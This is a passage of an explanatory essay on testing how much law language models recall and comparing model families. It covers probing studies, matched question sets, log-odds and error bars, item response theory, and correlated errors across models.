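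The third control, a classifier that uses only the words, matters a great deal in law. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) probed three open base models of up to 8 billion parameters for 26 fact patterns that lawyers use to compare trade-secret cases, such as whether the plaintiff took security measures. The study used thousands of short passages written by a language model, each showing one pattern. The probes identified all 26 patterns in every model with an AUC of at least 0.998, but a classifier that used only words and pairs of words did almost as well. The probes may therefore have picked up vocabulary with little legal meaning.

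Zhang and Ashley also looked for single features that track each pattern. In the smallest model, the best feature for "the information could be reverse-engineered" was also the best for "the defendant did reverse-engineer it". These facts are legally different, so the feature may track only their shared topic. Because the passages state the facts, the study tests whether a model recognises a legal pattern in a text, not whether it recalls a rule.

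### Facts that never reach the answer

The best evidence that models hold facts they do not state comes from outside law. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used about 1,700 questions with one right answer, such as who wrote a book. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the right one if it was missing. They defined knowledge as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one scores higher, and calculated it once with scores from a probe and once with scores from the model's output probabilities.

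For example, when asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. BMW makes an engine called the B58. In an illustration with two correct and four incorrect answers, the output probabilities ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one in three of the eight possible pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

The probe found more knowledge than the output did in all three models, by 40% on average. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B, which affects comparisons between families. These two models answered about equally well in the ordinary way (22.1% and 22.7%). When the right answer was among the candidates, the probe chose a correct one for 34.5% of the questions with Llama and 27.6% with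 Gemma. Llama may hold more of these facts than its answers suggest, or its activations may be easier for a linear probe to read.

Villuri and colleagues give a reason to doubt some claims that models hold knowledge they do not state. Their smallest model answered YES to all 1,200 logic problems, half of them wrongly, while a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. But most of this apparently hidden knowledge was already in the model's output. The difference between its probabilities for YES and NO separated the conclusions with an AUC of 0.89, without a probe. Moving the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

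Gekhman and colleagues' measure depends only on how answers rank, so a simple threshold can't explain their results. However, Villuri and colleagues also found that a classifier using ten visible features of the answer text matched or beat probes when models wrote their own answers. A legal version of the experiment would need such a classifier as a control, because citations to real statutes may look different from invented ones.

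### Probes across model families

Few studies look inside models for legal knowledge, and none seems to have tested whether a model has learned a statute or court holding that it fails to state. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (Onami, Ma and colleagues, 2026) identified the 0.5% of neurons, the network's individual units, that most influenced seven open-weight models' answers on each of seven tests. Three of the tests covered Chinese, American and Swiss law. Switching off the neurons identified for a test cut accuracy on that test to almost zero in most cases. In most of the models, the three legal tests had relatively many of these neurons in common.

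Onami and colleagues suggest that models use some of the same neurons for law across jurisdictions. But with those neurons switched off, scores fell to almost zero, far below what guessing would give on a multiple-choice test. The models had therefore probably stopped giving usable answers, even if they still held legal knowledge. The scores were also unstable, since switching off random neurons raised Llama 3.1's score on the Chinese test from 25.0% to 46.4%.

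The influential neurons clustered around the middle layers in the Gemma models, but in Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 they clustered in a different component, from the first layer to about two-thirds of the way through. Zhang and Ashley likewise found the best feature for reverse-engineerable information in layer 7 of one Qwen model, layer 9 of a larger one and layer 20 of Gemma 2. Feature numbers and layers in one model have no fixed counterpart in another, so a researcher has to train a separate probe for each model.

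Differences between tokenizers also make probe results hard to compare across families. One model may split "§ 1332(a)" into more pieces than another, so activations taken at its last token may not be comparable. Averaging over all the tokens, as Zhang and Ashley did, avoids the mismatch but can dilute the signal from the one number that matters. Larger models also give a probe more activation values to learn from. An AUC of 0.9 for one family and 0.8 for another is therefore weak evidence that the first has learned more law.

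A successful probe also does not show where the knowledge came from. According to *LUMOS* (2026), researchers who study models' answers or activations rarely check the models' training data. Using base models, as Zhang and Ashley did, at least rules out post-training as the source.

Outsiders cannot probe the activations of GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. The completion task that Calderon and colleagues used is the closest substitute because it needs only a prompt, and it suits statutes well because their wording is fixed. A tester could check whether a model completes § 1332(a) with the right figure, then ask for the figure in an ordinary question. A model that passes only the completion task has probably stored the text but can't readily use it.

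## How to compare legal knowledge across model families

A completion task can show that a model has stored the text of § 1332(a). But comparing model families on law as a whole takes hundreds of questions of several kinds, because a closed-book score depends on general ability, guessing and answer format as well as legal knowledge. A tester can separate these influences by giving every model five matched sets of questions.

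| Set | What the model gets | Rival explanation it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book law | Questions on real rules, with no legal text | None (this is the score to explain) |
| Closed-book questions from another field | Equally hard questions on, say, medicine | General ability and a larger store of facts of every kind |
| Law supplied | The same legal questions, with the rules in the prompt | Weaker reasoning or trouble with the format |
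| Invented law | Made-up rules and questions about them | Differences in reading and reasoning that memory of real law could mask |
| Law made after every model's cutoff | Questions on new rules, with no legal text | Guessing, clues in the wording, and a search tool left on |

Questions from any of the five sets may have appeared in a model's training data, so the tester has to write new questions about old legal rules, with parties and sums of money that no published test uses.

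Short questions without answer options suit all five sets, because they leave little room for guessing. The closed-book legal questions should ask for the rule directly, because the models that recall the law best don't always apply it best. Doubao-1.5-Pro was the best at reciting Chinese statutes, but it did worse than models with poorer recall when Xu and colleagues asked it which articles applied to a case.

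### Building the sets

The comparison field should depend on a large stock of facts, as law does. Medicine qualifies, and Molfetta and colleagues used it for this purpose. Mathematics is a poor choice because some model families may be unusually weak at it. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, found that one component, labeled general capability, accounted for about half the variance in benchmark scores. A second component, of borderline significance, mostly distinguished Claude models, which tended to be good at operating computers and worse at vision and hard mathematics. If mathematics were the comparison field, a Claude model might seem especially strong in law when it was only weak at mathematics. Using two or three comparison fields reduces this risk.

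To match legal and medical questions for difficulty, the tester can run candidate questions on a few models outside the comparison and keep those that the models get right equally often.

The set on new law can follow the method that Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) used in *Asking For An Old Friend*. They picked provisions of six German statutes at random, had a language model confirm that an amendment had changed something substantive, such as a deadline or a threshold, and had it write a case whose answer depends on the new version. In one case, a tenant sends an email in February 2025 objecting to the termination of a lease. The old law required a signed letter, but since 1 January 2025 an email has been enough. Without search, the models they tested did very badly on such questions.

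A model that answers from an old tenancy rule will get a question about the current rule wrong, so the tester should count answers that follow the old rule separately from other errors. Rules that didn't replace an earlier one, such as a new licensing scheme, give a cleaner baseline.

There is also little new law to test. Prior and colleagues wanted a harder version that combined several provisions, but too few had changed since November 2024. Every question must rely on law that changed after the latest cutoff among the tested models, so adding a very new model can leave hardly any questions.

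A program can generate questions for the test sets that put rules in the prompt. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) uses one to write reasoning tasks of adjustable complexity from the US Bankruptcy Code and compute the answers. The same approach would suit invented law, because a program can compute the answer under any rules the tester writes. Across the 13 models tested on OpenExempt, performance fell sharply only when the reasoning grew long or the facts included obfuscating statements. An invented-law set therefore needs some long problems, or all the strong models will score near the top.

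### A worked example

Suppose that models A and B get the scores below, in percent. All the numbers are invented.

| Set | Model A | Model B | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book law | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0.98 |
| Closed-book medicine | 75 | 60 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Law supplied | 90 | 85 | 5 | 0.46 |
| Invented law | 84 | 82 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Law made after the cutoff | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |

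Suppose model A outscores model B by 20 points in law and 15 in medicine, so only 5 points of its lead are specific to law. When the prompt supplies the relevant law, A's lead in law shrinks from 20 points to 5. B would still trail badly if its weakness were reasoning, so it was mostly missing knowledge.

A leads B by 20 points in law and 15 in medicine, so much of its lead in law may come from storing more facts of every kind, as larger models tend to. A lawyer choosing between the two for work without sources should look at the whole 20-point gap, while somebody who wants to know whether A's developer trained on more legal text should look at the 5-point difference between the gaps.

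The last two rows are checks. A and B do almost equally well on invented law, so they read and apply unfamiliar rules about equally well. Both do badly on new law, as expected. If A had scored 40 there, the tester would have to check whether a search tool was on or whether A's training cutoff was later than its developer had stated.

Percentage points mislead near the top of the scale, because a model that scores 90% can gain at most 10 points. Log-odds reduce this problem. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the number of right answers per wrong answer. In law, A's score of 80% means four right answers per wrong one, which gives log-odds of 1.39. B's score of 60% means 1.5 right answers per wrong one, which gives 0.41, so the gap is 0.98. In medicine the gap is 0.69. The difference of 0.29 means that the ratio of A's odds to B's is a third larger in law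 than in medicine.

Switching from points to log-odds matters most for the supplied-law set, where both scores are high. A's lead fell by three-quarters in points but by only a little over half in log-odds, from 0.98 to 0.46. Differences in reasoning probably explain little of the remaining gap, since the gap on invented law is only 0.14. A may still be drawing on background law that the prompt left out.

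A ceiling can also completely hide a model's relative strength in law. Suppose models C and D score 95% and 90% in law but 75% and 70% in medicine. C leads by 5 points in both fields, but its lead in log-odds is 0.75 in law and 0.25 in medicine.

Log-odds become unreliable very close to 100%. On 200 questions, scores of 99% and 98% differ by two answers, yet the gap in log-odds is 0.70, as large as A's lead in medicine. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group combines benchmarks into one index, handles this by including a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. A tester can apply a similar rule to question sets. If the questions are multiple choice, the tester has to correct for guessing before converting scores to log-odds.

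A model may also gain little from supplied law because it can't use the law. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, statutes chosen by experts raised Claude 3 Opus's score from 30.4 to 37.1 out of 100 but o3's only from 29.4 to 30.5.

### How many questions are enough

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from all the questions that the tester could have asked. If two models answer the same questions, the standard error of the gap between them is

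√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B),

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores and r is the correlation between the models' results on individual questions. The last term makes the gap more precise when the models find the same questions hard.

With 200 questions in each set and r = 0.5, A's 20-point lead in law has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The 5 points specific to law combine the errors of two gaps, so their margin is about 9 points and they could easily be noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point difference, the tester would need about 1,300 questions in each field, which is more than many published legal tests contain.

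Even these margins are too narrow if the questions are related. Ten questions on one statute give less information than ten on separate statutes, because a model that missed the statute in training will probably fail them all. Miller recommends clustering related questions when calculating the standard error, which made it three times larger on one reading test. A legal tester can cluster questions by statute or by case.

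Asking each question more than once also reduces the variance of the score. Under Miller's simple assumptions, averaging two answers cuts it by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance, because this can bias the score or even increase its variance. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for this kind of paired and clustered comparison.

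### Adjusting for general ability with many models

With twenty or more models, a tester can estimate how legal recall usually rises with general ability and look for models that depart from the pattern. The simplest way is a regression:

legal recall = a + b × general index + residual.

The regression uses legal recall in log-odds and finds the best-fitting a and b. A positive residual means a model recalls more law than its index predicts.

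The Epoch Capabilities Index is a convenient general index. Epoch AI assumes that a model with capability C will score σ(α(C − D)) on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α, where σ is the logistic function that probes also use. It estimates C, D and α together from many models and benchmarks, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, examined the residuals (the gaps between actual and predicted scores) of a similar statistical model fitted to 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding test, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test with images. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that developers optimise for different things. Residuals on a legal benchmark would be the same kind of evidence.

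The choice of index affects the residual. Epoch AI's benchmarks lean towards science, mathematics and coding, so a large model that recalls many facts but reasons poorly can get a low index. Mistral Large 3 recited German statutes far better than its general index would suggest, so it would have a large positive residual for law, but it might also have one for German history. Adding each model's closed-book score in medicine or history to the regression would help to show whether the strength is specific to law.

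Model size and release date are also easily confused with ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores is often a stand-in for model size. Because the sizes of recent commercial models are mostly secret, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses release date instead. Zhu found that one factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance shared by twelve benchmarks and closely tracked release date. After adjustment for date, its share was 59.6%, though the sample was too small to be sure of a drop. Zhu recommends comparing models from the same release window. For law, this also keeps their knowledge cutoffs closer together.

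Zhu examined four tests of professional and agentic work. A simple average of the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variance in scores on these tests, and a three-factor model predicted 81%. If law is similar, the part of a model's legal score that other benchmarks don't predict will be small, and a tester will need long question sets to measure it.

Adjusting for general ability can also remove some of the effect the tester is looking for. Epoch AI asks whether one underlying ability makes models good at everything, or whether developers improve many separate skills at once because customers want them all. In the second case, a developer that bought data on every subject would have bought legal data too, and the regression would count part of what its model learned about law as general ability, making the residual too low. The residual will also be too low for a model tuned to the benchmarks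 in the index. Epoch AI suspects such tuning is more common among open-weight models.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, makes the adjustment question by question. In its simplest form, the log-odds that model m answers question i correctly are θₘ + βᵢ, where θₘ is the model's overall strength and βᵢ is how easy the question is. A common extension multiplies θₘ by aᵢ, which is larger for questions that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. With either formula, a stronger model has the better chance on every question, so neither can represent a model that is unusually good at law. The tester can add a term for that:

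log-odds = aᵢθₘ + βᵢ + δₘLᵢ,

where Lᵢ is 1 for legal questions and 0 for the rest. The new quantity δₘ measures how much better the model does on law than its overall strength predicts. If every question were equally hard and aᵢ were always 1, δ in the worked example would be 0.29 higher for A than for B.

*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes a more flexible version, which gives every model and question a position on a map. The closer a model is to a question, the more likely it is to answer correctly. The map might place one family near the questions on German statutes and another near those on Chinese statutes, without the tester having to label the questions by country.

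A third option is to build a capability index for law. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions of its general capability index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates a model's capability from its scores in one field. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI requires at least two benchmarks per field, and added 34 for cybersecurity because the general index had almost none. Law would probably need similar additions, limited to closed-book tests, because LegalBench mostly measures how well models interpret supplied text.

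### How few independent families there are

Models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others. According to Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73, or 0.68 when they cover different kinds of task. Some of this correlation comes from comparing models released years apart, since a 2025 model beats a 2019 one at nearly everything.

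Models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed.

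*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much correlated errors reduce the independence of models' judgments. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. If k models' errors have an average correlation of φ, the models are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6.

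Choosing models from different families makes their errors only slightly less correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained probes to read true/false judgments from the activations of 15 open-weight models. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. By Kohli's formula, a correlation of 0.26 means that ten models, each from a different family, count as about three independent votes. Neither study tested legal recall, so the correlation for law could be higher or lower.

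If eight families all fail to state a rule, their training text may share a gap or the question may be faulty, so it doesn't follow that eight developers separately left the rule out. But shared errors make the difference between two models easier to measure, because they raise r in Miller's formula.

Error bars for claims about model families should be calculated by resampling families. Tieman and Markou (2026) faced a similar problem in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, which compares 38 models in 703 pairs. Because each model appears in 37 pairs, they resampled whole models to calculate their intervals. A legal tester can draw whole families at random, with replacement, and repeat the regression on each sample. With seven or eight families the resulting interval is itself rough, so the tester should also publish each family's residuals.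 Testing ten models from one company instead of three adds little to a comparison between families.

### Running the test

- Turn search off for every closed-book set. Prior and colleagues found that web search helped unpredictably and drew models towards new provisions when an older version governed the case.
- Ask each question in several wordings and in both directions, from rule to citation and from citation to rule, and average the results.
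- Report the shares of right, wrong and declined answers separately. A second run that tells the model to answer every question shows how much its refusals were hiding.
- Give every model the same limit on reasoning tokens, and run it without extended reasoning as well if the developer allows that. Settings such as "high" mean different things at different companies.
- Use fresh questions and keep them private. Testing a commercial model sends the questions to its developer, so the next round needs new ones.
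- Mark answers against a fixed key where possible. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge inflates the scores of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company.
- Test the base model alongside the finished one wherever the developer has released it.

The last rule excludes the strongest commercial models. A tester can still run a closed model on all five sets and include it in the regression. This lets the tester estimate whether the model recalls more law than another model and whether that lead is specific to law, but not at which stage of training it learned that law.

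Finding the training stage at which a model learned the law requires open weights for both the base model and the finished one. The tester can then give both the same statutory sentence to complete and read the probability each assigns to the correct figure, which avoids sampling noise. The tester can also train probes on both models.

Linking recall to particular documents also requires open training text. The models released with such text are mostly small and will need easier questions, but if the commercial models also answer some of these easier questions, item response theory can put both groups on one scale.
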